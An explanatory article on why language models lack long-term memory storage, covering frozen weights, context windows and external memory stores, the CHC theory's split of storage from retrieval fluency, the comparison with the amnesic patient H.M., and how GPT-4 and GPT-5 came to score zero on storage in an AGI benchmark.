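# Long-term memory and continual learning in language models: why they score near zero and whether it matters

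## What memory and continual learning mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic, both run on such models. The models can answer questions about chemistry or French grammar without looking anything up, and can follow a conversation hundreds of pages long. But on their own they cannot carry information from one conversation into a later one. They lack long-term memory storage, which is the ability to acquire new information from experience and keep it. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues measured GPT-4 and GPT-5 against a theory of human intelligence, and both models scored zero on long-term memory storage.

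### Training, release and the end of a session

Whatever a model can do unaided depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that turn input text into a prediction. Training sets them. The developer feeds in a stretch of real text, the model predicts the next word, and a procedure called gradient descent works out how much each weight contributed to the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. With θ for the weights, L for the error and η for a small step size, one step is

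θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

and training repeats it over an enormous body of text. Nobody enters facts one by one. The facts that a model can recite are a side effect of learning to predict text, as Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*, a tutorial, explains. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Meets Brain*, a survey of memory in brains and machines, point to two weaknesses of knowledge acquired this way. It stops at the date when training stopped, and it consists of probabilities rather than records, so a model can produce a fluent falsehood where its evidence was thin.

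After training, the developer stops changing the weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes current models as being trained, frozen, evaluated and then released. Freezing makes the evaluation meaningful because the public gets the same weights that were tested, so the results hold until the next version. There are also practical reasons to freeze the weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026) cites the cost and complexity of constant updates. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) judge that for most applications, updating the weights during a conversation would cause a noticeable delay. Providers also save a great deal by running many users' requests through one shared set of weights, and the forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*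 points out that they would lose this saving if each user had separate weights.

Developers release new versions of their models, and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the interval between these central updates at weeks to months. Each release is a product decision that doesn't depend on what any particular user said to the model.

A chat still feels continuous because of the software around the model. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless", so to continue a conversation, an application sends the earlier messages again with the new one. Developers can instead send a reference to a saved response, but OpenAI still bills them for all the earlier text as input. Once the session ends, if nothing brings the transcript back, the model is exactly as it was before the conversation. *Learning on the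 Job* (Tablan, 2026) describes how this affects AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. An agent that resolves a difficult request today has to work out the solution again when the same request arrives tomorrow. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a software developer who repeats the same instructions to an assistant day after day, with no effect on its weights.

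### Weights, context window and external store

Suppose a user mentions on Monday that a deadline has moved from 1 March to 15 March. That information could be stored in any of three places.

The weights are one place a model can store information. Training writes to them, the model uses them every time it runs, and later training can overwrite them. The new date would enter the weights only if the developer trained the model on Monday's conversation, and nobody could then identify the number that held it. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) rate memory inside the model as the hardest kind to audit or delete in *Learning to Remember*, their survey of memory mechanisms.

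Monday's message enters the context window, which is the text and other input that a model can take into account at one time. Users and software add text to the window, and the model reads it through attention, a mechanism that relates each piece of text to the pieces before it. The contents are lost when the session ends or the text exceeds the window's limit. Providers measure that limit in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* estimates that 128,000 tokens hold about as much as a 300-page book, and Liang and colleagues report windows on the scale of millions of tokens. Long windows require a lot of computation because the work of standard attention grows with the square of the length.

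The remaining place is an external store, meaning files, notes or a database outside the weights. The model or the surrounding software writes to the store, and a search or file command copies the relevant part back into the context window. The information is lost when someone deletes it or the search fails to find it. Anthropic's *Memory tool* works this way, with a directory of files that Claude can create, read, update and delete, and that persist between sessions. The memory feature in Anthropic's consumer product also uses an external store. Anthropic's help page gives the example of a user who mentions that a deadline has moved. Claude saves this during the chat, and the next conversation starts with it. Van Duijn and colleagues call the code that manages this process the harness, and define an agent as a model plus its harness.

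On Friday, the assistant may give the right date even though none of its weights have changed, because a line of text was copied from a file into the context window. Something had to decide that the deadline was worth saving, and something has to deal with the old note that still lists 1 March. Han and colleagues distinguish memory from retrieval for this reason. A search tool finds passages and a long window holds more of them, but a memory system must also choose what to keep, settle conflicts and discard what is out of date.

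### Stages of memory in people

Psychologists divide remembering into stages. Encoding turns an experience into a pattern in the brain, consolidation makes the pattern stable, storage keeps it over time, and retrieval brings it back into use. Consolidation matters most here. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that it happens in at least two ways. A rapid process begins during or soon after learning, while the person is awake. A slower one runs during sleep. The brain replays recent patterns, and the hippocampus, which records new experiences quickly, passes these patterns to the neocortex, which learns gradually and keeps knowledge for the long term. The transfer loses detail but extracts what is general and fits it into what the person already knows.

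Psychologists also distinguish working memory, which holds and manipulates information in active attention, from long-term memory. The difference depends on whether the information has left attention before it is recalled, not on how much time has passed. A phone number that someone repeats under their breath for ten minutes, for example, stays in working memory the whole time. *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009) quotes William James, who in 1890 described long-term recollection as the revival of something that had been "absent from consciousness altogether."

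Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* calls the window a "working memory" for the model. The label fits reasonably well, because the window is limited and temporary, and its contents are available for immediate use. Reading a prompt resembles encoding, and fetching a note resembles retrieval. The parallel does not extend to consolidation, because a released model has no process that moves anything from the window into the weights. Many products do shorten a long conversation into a summary so that work can continue, which engineers call compaction. Han and colleagues warn against comparing this to consolidation, arguing that compressing and deleting text are policy choices by the system's designers, not counterparts of a biological process.

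### Continual learning and forgetting

In machine learning, continual learning means improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping what was learned earlier. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes a common experimental design in which researchers train a model on a series of tasks and, after each one, test it on all the tasks so far.

The usual problem is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. Suppose a model answers 90% of medical questions correctly, then trains on legal documents, and afterwards answers only 60% of the same medical questions correctly. This can happen because the same weights serve both subjects. If the new material is all law, L in the formula for a training step measures errors on law alone, and nothing in the calculation protects the weights that medicine depended on.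 The model's weights also store what it learned about refusing dangerous requests, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that learning while in use could weaken that too.

Stability is a model's ability to retain performance on earlier tasks, and plasticity is its ability to learn from new data. *FIRE* (2026) describes a trade-off between them, in which strong stability can make a model rigid and too much plasticity makes it lose past knowledge. Plasticity can also decline as a model trains. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines whether a model that has already trained for a long time can still improve on new data within a fixed training budget. Freezing a model's weights makes it perfectly stable but prevents it from storing anything new in them.

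There is less agreement on whether a model's weights must change for its learning to count as continual learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says they must, which excludes saved chats and retrieved documents. Behrouz and colleagues also count in-context learning, in which material in the context window changes the model's behaviour. They consider it an efficient form of continual learning, though its gains disappear with the context. Tablan goes further and applies the term to a frozen model with an external memory of rules drawn from past successes and mistakes. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the definition a tester adopts can determine whether a model passes a test of learning.

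### The comparison with amnesia

Writers on this subject often compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories after the condition begins but keep many of their old ones. Behrouz and colleagues make this comparison, arguing that a model has the immediate present in its context window and the distant past in its weights, with nothing to connect them.

The best-known case is Henry Molaison (1926–2008), known in scientific papers as H.M. Drugs did not control his epilepsy, so in 1953 the neurosurgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes, including part of the hippocampus. The operation reduced the seizures but, as *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* recounts, unexpectedly left him with severe and lasting amnesia, and he said that "every day is alone in itself".

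Squire reviews five decades of tests on H.M. He recognised people who had become famous before his operation at least as well as others his age did, but did badly with faces from the 1950s and 1960s. His intellect was intact. He could repeat back six or seven digits, and once held on to a three-digit number for 15 minutes by rehearsing it constantly. When his attention moved to another topic, he forgot both the number and the whole episode.

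The psychologist Brenda Milner asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which is awkward for anyone at first. He learned the skill in ten trials and kept it across three days, yet by the end he did not remember ever doing the task before. The finding helped to establish that the brain has several memory systems. Conscious memory for facts and events (declarative memory) depends on the region that H.M. had lost, while skills and habits depend on other structures. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, a philosophical critique, objects to a neat division between skill and knowledge because H.M. received verbal instructions afresh each time and used them. That is a fair point about how he was able to begin, but it does not explain why his tracing improved from one day to the next.

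A frozen model resembles H.M. in that it has a large stock of old knowledge and performs competently in the moment, but can't store anything new for the long term. The usual comparison understates the model's deficit, however, because H.M. could still learn some things. His surgery damaged one memory system and spared others, so he got better at tracing a star in a mirror over three days of practice. Freezing stops change in all the weights at once, so the model can't acquire skills either. If it is given the same puzzle in a new session on three successive days, with the same instructions and no notes, any difference between the first day and the third is chance. H.M. could also retain some new facts. Years after the operation, he could draw an accurate floor plan of a house he had moved into since.

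The comparison with amnesia is too harsh in other ways. H.M. could hold a few digits in mind but lost them when distracted, while a model can work with a book's worth of text and retain it when the user changes the subject. It can also learn an unfamiliar notation or writing style from a few examples in that text. An external store helps a model much as a diary helps an amnesic patient, but *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that models with such aids already stay coherent on knowledge tasks far better than any person with amnesia could. The causes also differ, since H.M.'s surgery was irreversible, while a developer can resume training a model at any time but chooses not to because of cost, speed and safety.

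The comparison identifies a real gap, but how serious it looks depends on whether we examine the patient alone or the patient with his diary. Should a model's memory include only what changes its weights, or also what it can read back from a file? And how much does general capability depend on either kind of memory?

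## How psychologists separate learning efficiency from retrieval fluency

The score of zero for storage depends on categories that psychologists developed for people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored the retrieval of existing knowledge separately, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 each got 4 out of 10 for it. Before 2018, the theory behind these categories treated storage and retrieval as a single ability. A combined score would have partly hidden that the models stored nothing.

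### How tests become abilities

Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges mental abilities in layers. Narrow abilities, such as remembering which name goes with which face, are at the bottom. Related narrow abilities form a broad ability, such as working memory or fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). Carroll placed general intelligence, known as g, above the broad abilities, while Horn denied that g was a real ability. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that both men disliked the impression that they had agreed on one theory, and recommends speaking of a family of CHC theories.

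The groupings come from factor analysis. Researchers give many tests to many people and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. The correlations are generally positive, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Some tests correlate more strongly than this general tendency would predict, and factor analysis explains the excess by assuming that they share an unobserved factor. In one common version, a person's score on test i is

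xᵢ = aᵢg + bᵢF + eᵢ

Here F is a broad ability, e is whatever is peculiar to the test, and the loadings a and b measure how strongly the test reflects g and F. If all the scores are in standard units and g, F and e are uncorrelated, two tests of the same broad ability have the correlation

rᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ

McGrew's paper analyses 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. Memory for Names and Visual–Auditory Learning, which both involve learning new pairings, had loadings of .48 and .44 on a learning factor. This shared factor adds .48 × .44, or about .21, to the correlation that g alone would give them.

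The results of factor analysis depend on which tests researchers include, since they can't identify a factor without enough tests of it. Carroll thought the method was more useful for telling abilities apart than for showing that they are the same. If scores on two tests are uncorrelated, different mental processes probably produce them, but a correlation doesn't establish that one process produces both.

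### One broad ability becomes two

The older broad ability was long-term storage and retrieval (Glr). Course material from Sacramento State defines it as the ability to store information in long-term memory and later retrieve it fluently through association. It excludes what a person knows, which belongs to other broad abilities. As in the general distinction between working and long-term memory, the tasks done between storage and retrieval matter more than the length of the delay.

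Glr combined tests of how much new material a person can recall with tests that involve no new learning, such as naming as many animals as possible in a minute. Cattell had listed memory and retrieval fluency as separate capacities, and Carroll's 1993 survey also included a distinct retrieval ability. In a 2012 review of CHC theory, Joel Schneider and Kevin McGrew sorted the narrow abilities within Glr into these two groups. In their 2018 update, they made each group a broad ability of its own, learning efficiency (Gl) and retrieval fluency (Gr).

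| Broad ability | Narrow ability | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Gl | Associative memory: linking unrelated items | Learn the names of invented creatures, then name each from its picture |
| Gl | Meaningful memory: retaining connected material | Hear a short story and retell it |
| Gl | Free recall: remembering a collection in any order | Hear a long list of words and repeat as many as possible |
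| Gr | Ideational fluency: producing ideas on a theme | Name as many foods as possible in a minute |
| Gr | Word fluency: producing words that share a feature other than meaning | List words that begin with S |
| Gr | Naming facility: naming familiar things quickly | Name a page of common objects against the clock |
| Gr | Expressional fluency: finding different ways to say something | Reword one sentence several times |
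| Gr | Alternative solution fluency: finding several answers to a practical problem | List ways to recover a key from a drain |
| Gr | Figural fluency: drawing many different things | Turn a row of identical circles into different objects |

The Woodcock–Johnson, a widely used set of intelligence tests that McGrew co-writes, adopted the division in its fifth edition, which *Test Review* (2025) dates to February 2025. Its publisher, Riverside Insights, explains in *Are there new or updated clusters in Woodcock-Johnson V?* that the old Glr score is now two scores, "Long-Term Storage (Gl)" and "Retrieval Fluency (Gr)". Psychologists were therefore using the word "storage" for people several months before Hendrycks and colleagues applied it to machines.

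### How good the evidence for the split is

Fluency tests fitted poorly within Glr. In *Construct Validity of Fluency and Implications for the Factorial Structure of Memory*, Jewsbury and Bowden (2017) examined five data sets and found that fluency was more closely related to processing speed and acquired knowledge than to Glr. This makes sense because naming animals against the clock requires knowing many animals and working quickly. They concluded that fluency might also be a separate broad ability. Their results are a good reason to take fluency out of Glr, but leave some doubt about whether it should stand alone or be grouped with speed.

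McGrew's 46-test analysis does not settle whether learning efficiency and retrieval fluency are separate abilities. It produced ten broad factors, and none of them was retrieval. Psychologists now classify two of the tests, Retrieval Fluency and Rapid Picture Naming, under Gr, but in this analysis they loaded on processing speed, at .25 and .43. In a follow-up with 670 of the participants, McGrew combined those two tests into a retrieval score and calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two scores are related after removing what they share with all the others. Retrieval had a partial correlation of .39 with processing speed, whereas learning efficiency was linked to fluid reasoning and visual processing. Retrieval and learning efficiency therefore seem to be related to different abilities, but because McGrew grouped the two retrieval tests in advance, the follow-up can't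 show that retrieval is a separate ability.

The most direct support comes from *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023), which applied the same kind of analysis to 20 tests taken by 3,258 people aged 9 to 19. The tests formed seven clusters, one of which consisted of two fluency tests, and the paper concludes that separating Gr from Glr was right. However, none of the 20 tests measured learning efficiency. The researchers had left out the two candidates, Visual–Auditory Learning and Story Recall, because earlier reviews questioned whether they measured a specific broad ability well. Adding them back made the clusters less distinct. McGrew and colleagues therefore call for more work on the validity of Gl, using tests from outside the Woodcock–Johnson. Their study supports retrieval fluency as a separate ability much better than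 it supports learning efficiency, where language models score zero.

Neither paper reports a direct correlation between the two abilities. The 46-test analysis has no retrieval factor, and the main network in the other study has no learning tests. The correlation in people is very likely positive, as it is for mental abilities generally. In one version of the 46-test analysis, Gl loaded .83 on g. Squaring that loading suggests that g accounts for about 69% of the differences between people in Gl, leaving only about 31% for everything specific to learning.

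Critics think that such remainders are too small to be useful. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2019 critique of CHC theory by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom. Canivez and his collaborators, as summarised by their opponents McGrew and colleagues, argue that testers can measure g reliably in an individual but not the broad abilities, which add almost nothing to the prediction of school achievement. Other critics analysed similar Woodcock–Johnson samples and failed to find all the broad abilities. McGrew and colleagues reply that the critics assume a dominant g from the start in their statistical models, which leaves the broad abilities with only what is left over. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how much extra prediction would be enough to matter.

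Another objection is that the reasoning is circular. The Woodcock–Johnson's developers used CHC theory to design their tests and then cited the results as support for the theory. McGrew accepts that this criticism had some merit in the early years but considers it out of date. The paper cites an analysis of six test batteries, with more than 3,900 participants, that supported the CHC classification of 65 out of 66 tests. This is strong evidence for the classification as a whole but weaker evidence for any particular division within it.

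### Fluent models that store nothing

The critics' objection matters most to a psychologist deciding whether a child needs separate scores for learning and fluency. If the two scores usually rise and fall together, the second adds little. Language models don't follow this pattern. GPT-5 can list animals, reword a sentence or suggest six uses for a brick, but it can't store anything new.

A healthy person would rarely have this profile, both because the test scores are correlated and because people can only retrieve what they have learned. They learned their vocabulary with the same memory that they use to learn new words today, so someone who had never been able to store information would have very little to retrieve. Learning and retrieval can diverge when a person loses the capacity to learn after years of using it, as H.M. did after surgery. Alzheimer's disease can also separate memory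 scores that are correlated in healthy people. A language model already has this separation when it is released.

We know from how a frozen model works that it can retrieve information without storing anything new. This is a stronger reason to score learning efficiency and retrieval fluency separately in machines than any the factor analyses provide. Those analyses describe how people differ from one another, and the same groupings may not suit a system that acquires knowledge in a completely different way.

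If fluency in people largely reflects knowledge and speed, a model trained on much of the internet that writes faster than anyone can speak should do very well on fluency tests. But Hendrycks and colleagues already score general knowledge and speed separately, so a fluency score may partly count the same strengths twice. They also add retrieval precision, the ability to recall facts without making things up, which is not one of the narrow abilities under Gr in people. This is a sensible addition for systems that invent facts, but it means a model's retrieval score and a person's Gr score measure different things.

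### From learning efficiency to storage

Learning efficiency is how much someone learns for a given amount of time and effort. Zerr and colleagues (2018) tested this by having adults learn foreign-language word pairs. The people who learned faster also remembered more after a delay, even though they had spent less time studying. The differences between people were consistent over 30 hours in a study of 281 participants, and over three years among the 46 people who returned from a second study. *Individual Differences in Learning Efficiency* contrasts the better memory of fast learners with the well-known experimental result that conditions that slow learning tend to improve later memory. Slowing a person's learning can help that person remember, even though naturally slow learners tend to remember less than fast ones.

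Learning and retention go together in people, so a short test of how well someone learns names gives a reasonable idea of how well that person will remember them later. In Carroll's last published analysis, Memory for Names loaded .70 on the learning factor, and a delayed version of the same test loaded .73.

That inference fails for a language model. A model can repeat twenty invented word pairs perfectly while they remain in its context window, even after an unrelated task that would push them out of a person's short-term memory. It could therefore get an excellent score on a human test of learning efficiency given within one session, even though it will remember nothing the next day.

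Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a system to "stably acquire, consolidate, and store" what it learns. Their version keeps associative and meaningful memory and places the recall of unordered sets under a new heading, verbatim memory. It also adds abilities that matter for an assistant, such as consistently applying a user's corrections over time without a reminder. But none of these definitions covers how much practice the learner needs. The main question for machines has become whether they retain anything at all, while psychologists who test people take some storage for granted and are interested in how efficiently a person learns.

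A simple ratio makes the difference clear. Let R be the number of items that a system recalls after a delay, and C the cost of learning them, in repetitions, time or computation. Then

efficiency = R / C

For a frozen model with no external store, R is zero however many times it sees a fact, so measuring efficiency would add nothing. Efficiency becomes important once a system can retain information. Suppose two systems each recall 18 out of 20 new facts a week later, but one read each fact once and the other needed 500 rounds of training. A test of storage would give them the same score, but anyone teaching them a new job would quickly notice that the second learns more slowly.

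## How current models came to be scored at zero

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." To measure how close a system comes, they score it out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten broad abilities derived from CHC theory. Long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval are two of the ten. Kevin McGrew, who helped separate the two in the theory of human intelligence, is one of the paper's 33 authors.

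The abilities are weighted equally because no one knows much about which ones matter most in a machine. In people, reasoning tests predict performance on other mental tests well, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this may not hold for AI systems. They accept that other weightings could be reasonable. Their framework is a collection of tasks with examples, which anyone can try on a system. Scoring is left to human judgement, and they expect that scores may vary from person to person.

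### The storage tasks

Associative memory is worth 4 of the 10 points for storage, and meaningful memory and verbatim memory are worth 3 each. In one associative task, the evaluator shows the system several faces with a name for each, and later asks for the name that goes with a face. For meaningful memory, the system reads a new 3,000-word story and later answers questions about its plot and the characters' motives, which doesn't require remembering the exact wording. Verbatim tasks require exact recall, such as reproducing a phone number.

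| Group | Task | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Cross-modal association | 2 | Name a person from a face or a voice |
| Associative | Personalization | 1 | Keep using the Oxford comma because the user once asked for it |
| Associative | Procedures | 1 | Encrypt a message with a cipher learned earlier, given only its name |
| Meaningful | Story recall | 1 | Explain the central conflict of a short story |
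| Meaningful | Movie recall | 1 | Explain why a character in a film acted in a certain way |
| Meaningful | Episodic context | 1 | Say whether the user mentioned one topic before or after another |
| Verbatim | Short sequence | 1 | Reproduce a phone number, a limerick or a three-step proof |
| Verbatim | Set recall | 1 | List 10 to 20 words in any order |
| Verbatim | Design recall | 1 | Redraw a circuit diagram with its labels |

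In one personalization example, a user mentions that their weight has gone up from 155 to 160 pounds. After a week's worth of other experiences, the user asks for their body mass index, and the system has to use the new weight without being reminded.

### Two rules and a delay

Hendrycks and colleagues set two rules for all the storage tasks. The system must encounter the material in one session and recall it in a new one, and the evaluator must disable external tools such as internet search.

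Most of the tasks also have a delay of "48 hours' worth of experiences", and a few have a week's worth. The delay is measured in activity rather than clock time, so leaving a computer idle for two days would not satisfy it, and a fast system might get through two days' worth of text in much less than two days. Someone reading without a break at 250 words a minute would cover 720,000 words in 48 hours, which is roughly the scale involved if the experiences are text. The paper gives no such conversion, and it doesn't specify whether the experiences should be conversations, documents or video. This matters because two days of video would contain far more data than two days of text.

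The delay and the new session test different things. A delay filled with other activity tests whether a memory survives interference, which was H.M.'s difficulty whenever his attention moved to another topic. Starting a new session removes the original material from the context window. A model that can't store it anywhere else would fail even if the new session began one second after the old one ended.

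### The retrieval tasks

Retrieval has 6 points for fluency and 4 for avoiding hallucination (stating invented facts as if they were true). Each of the six fluency abilities listed under Gr in people is worth one point. To earn it, a system has to do at least as well as a typical well-educated adult, usually within 60 seconds. It might have to list uses for a pencil, or draw as many different designs as it can by connecting dots with four straight lines.

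The hallucination tasks include questions with false premises. When asked for the key strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, a system should respond that he never fought there. To meet the pass mark set by Hendrycks and colleagues, a system without tools must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of highly specific factual questions.

### The scores

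| Broad ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| **Long-term memory storage** | **0** | **0** |
| **Long-term memory retrieval** | **4** | **4** |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

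GPT-4 scored zero in four abilities, while GPT-5 scored zero only in storage. Storage accounts for 10 of the 43 points GPT-5 missed, more than any other ability.

On retrieval, both models scored 4 out of 6 for fluency and 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucination. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say which four kinds of fluency the models passed. GPT-4's points must have come from the four verbal tasks (producing ideas, finding words, rewording sentences and suggesting solutions), because the other two need vision or drawing and it scored zero for perceiving and generating images. GPT-5 probably passed the same four, since the paper describes its handling of images and sound as slow.

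The zero for hallucination depends on the pass mark. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), an article explaining the results, reports that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of SimpleQA questions. Reducing that to 6% would be a great improvement, but the model would still fail. The article also reports that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less often than OpenAI's, though still more often than people do.

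### Why a frozen model gets no points for storage

The zero for storage has a different cause, and we can derive it without running a test. A model could keep new information in its weights, its context window or an external store. Developers freeze the weights at release, and the new session starts with an empty window. If the ban on tools also covers external stores, the model has nowhere to keep the information.

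We can put this in symbols. Let θ be the weights, m the material from the first session, q the later question and a the answer. While the material is still in the window, the model produces an answer with probability

p(a | m, q; θ)

In a new session without tools, this becomes

p(a | q; θ)

The material m is no longer present and θ is unchanged, so the model will give the same range of answers whether or not the first session happened. Its gain, meaning how much better it does with its past experience than without it, is therefore exactly zero. A larger or more capable model would have a different θ, but m would still be missing.

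A model with a gain of zero can still answer some questions correctly. If the evaluator asks whether the user mentioned X before or after Y, a model that guesses will be right about half the time. It may also guess an invented botanist's hobby correctly. A careful evaluator would give no points for these guesses, because the model would have done equally well without the earlier session.

Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, gives the same explanation in an article with Laura Hiscott, which describes current models as "frozen" after training and as resetting with each new session. OpenAI had already acknowledged the limitation when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the model still lacked several important things, such as the ability to "continuously learn" after launch, according to *‘It’s missing something’* (2025), a news article on the race to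 build AGI.

### What the paper leaves unclear

Hendrycks and colleagues report a zero for each of the three groups of storage tasks but publish no results for the nine tasks within them. A reader can't tell whether they ran every task or reasoned, as above, that a frozen model was bound to fail. The bare model would score zero either way, but only a test could establish what a product with a memory feature remembers.

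Most of the storage tasks also lack a pass mark, although set recall is an exception, with a threshold of 90%. One task involves "several" fictional people with a couple of details each, and evaluators have to decide how many details are enough. The storage tasks also offer no partial credit, whereas the framework gives half the points for rudimentary ability in mathematics. A system that remembered a little could therefore get the same zero as one that remembered nothing.

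The paper's wording is inconsistent. The tables give GPT-4 and GPT-5 0%, but the discussion section puts current models "near 0%", and another passage describes the two models as lacking "appreciable" storage. The evaluators may have seen traces of memory too weak to earn a point, had other models in mind, or simply written loosely. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

The largest uncertainty is what the ban on tools covers. By the time of the paper, ChatGPT could save facts about a user and bring them into later conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether this feature is a forbidden tool or part of the system under test. Their one example, internet search, does little to clarify this, because no search engine could find a phone number that a user mentioned in a private chat. They don't mention a store of notes, which is the tool that would make a difference.

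Some evidence suggests that Hendrycks and colleagues counted the memory feature as part of the system. The storage tasks describe what a user would notice, such as a preference that carries over to the next week, and the definition of storage does not mention weights. They also note that GPT-5 answered questions in "Auto" mode, a setting in the ChatGPT app that lets software decide how long the model should reason. They therefore probably ran at least some of the tests in the app, where the memory feature was available.

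The stricter reading, in which the zero describes a model without its saved notes, is probably right. "A Definition of AGI" bans tools in its retrieval tasks to test the model's internal knowledge, and its ban on storage tools presumably has the same purpose. It also treats long contexts and document search as workarounds that hide a lack of memory, and saved notes would probably count as another. Khoja and Hiscott describe a model that resets with every session, which fits GPT-5 by itself but not ChatGPT with its memory switched on.

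### What ChatGPT could remember at the time

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a user who likes meeting notes to have headlines, bullet points and a summary of action items. ChatGPT saves the preference and formats later notes that way. This task is very similar to the personalization task in the storage battery.

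On 10 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a second kind of memory, which drew on a user's past conversations as well as the saved list. Paying users had it first, and free users got a lighter version in June. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, observed that ChatGPT could now "behave as if it has recall over prior conversations". Both kinds were in use when GPT-5 came out that August. Users could switch them off, or open a temporary chat that neither used nor updated them, so an evaluator could easily have tested GPT-5 with or without memory.

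A user guide quoted on OpenAI's community forum in *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025) warns that chat history "doesn't retain every detail" and advises users to save anything important. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about a newer version of the feature, acknowledges that saved memories in the old version depended on strong cues, such as an explicit instruction to remember something, and tended to go out of date. It adds that the process that drew on past chats was never good enough to work without saved memories.

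With this feature switched on, ChatGPT would have had a good chance of earning the point for personalization. It might also have earned the points for short sequences and sets if the evaluator had asked it to save the items, and it had some chance of summarising last week's conversations. Remembering faces, voices and circuit diagrams would have been much harder, since OpenAI describes the memories as details, preferences and insights from chats. This suggests a score of a few points out of 10, though nobody has published such a test. GPT-5's total would have risen only slightly, to perhaps 60%, but it would no longer have been true that the system as a whole stored nothing.

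OpenAI's own tests support this estimate. Some questions require a fact from an earlier chat, as when a user asks what equipment would suit "my photography setup" without naming the camera. Others test whether ChatGPT follows a known preference, or recognises that a trip it has on record is over. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the 2025 memory system scored 67.9% for recalling facts, 55.3% for following preferences and 52.2% for staying accurate as time passed. The 2026 system scored 82.8%, 71.3% and 75.1%.

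These percentages aren't comparable with points in the storage battery. OpenAI wrote the questions, which cover facts and preferences about users but no films, faces or verbatim proofs. There is also no published result with memory switched off, so we can't calculate the gain. Even without memory, a restaurant recommendation can suit a vegetarian by luck. Guessing is a much less likely explanation for factual recall, because few people own the same camera, underwater housing and flash. So ChatGPT in 2025 was clearly carrying some information between sessions.

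Commentators disagreed about whether to call this memory. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a blog post from the time of the launch, lists memory among the functions that current AI may lack, but calls the point debatable because ChatGPT "has a form of memory". In *Continual Learning*, a blog post about the paper, chrhenning argues instead that models can neither update their weights after release nor control an external memory in a structured way. The claim about weights is correct, but the claim about external memory is too strong, because ChatGPT was already choosing details to save and deleting them when users asked.

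### Scores for later models

Nobody appears to have published a storage score for a model released in 2026, under either this framework or Google DeepMind's comparable taxonomy. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Khoja and Hiscott ended their article with Khoja's forecast of a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a note added later, Khoja wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in those figures, but he gave no new scores.

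Other writers have worked from the old results. In his 2026 post *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 running with agent software to beat GPT-5's 57%, "especially for memory", though he doubts it would reach 100% on every ability. His guess is reasonable given what external memory stores can do, but he did not test it.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculates the totals without testing any models again. The objection here is that an ordinary average lets strength in mathematics make up for a complete absence of storage. Fourati instead uses a family of averages, in which s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities:

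Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further. At p = 0, the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, replaces the formula. Averaging the results for p between −1 and 1 gives GPT-4 a total of 7% and GPT-5 24%, compared with the 58% that Hendrycks and colleagues first reported for GPT-5.

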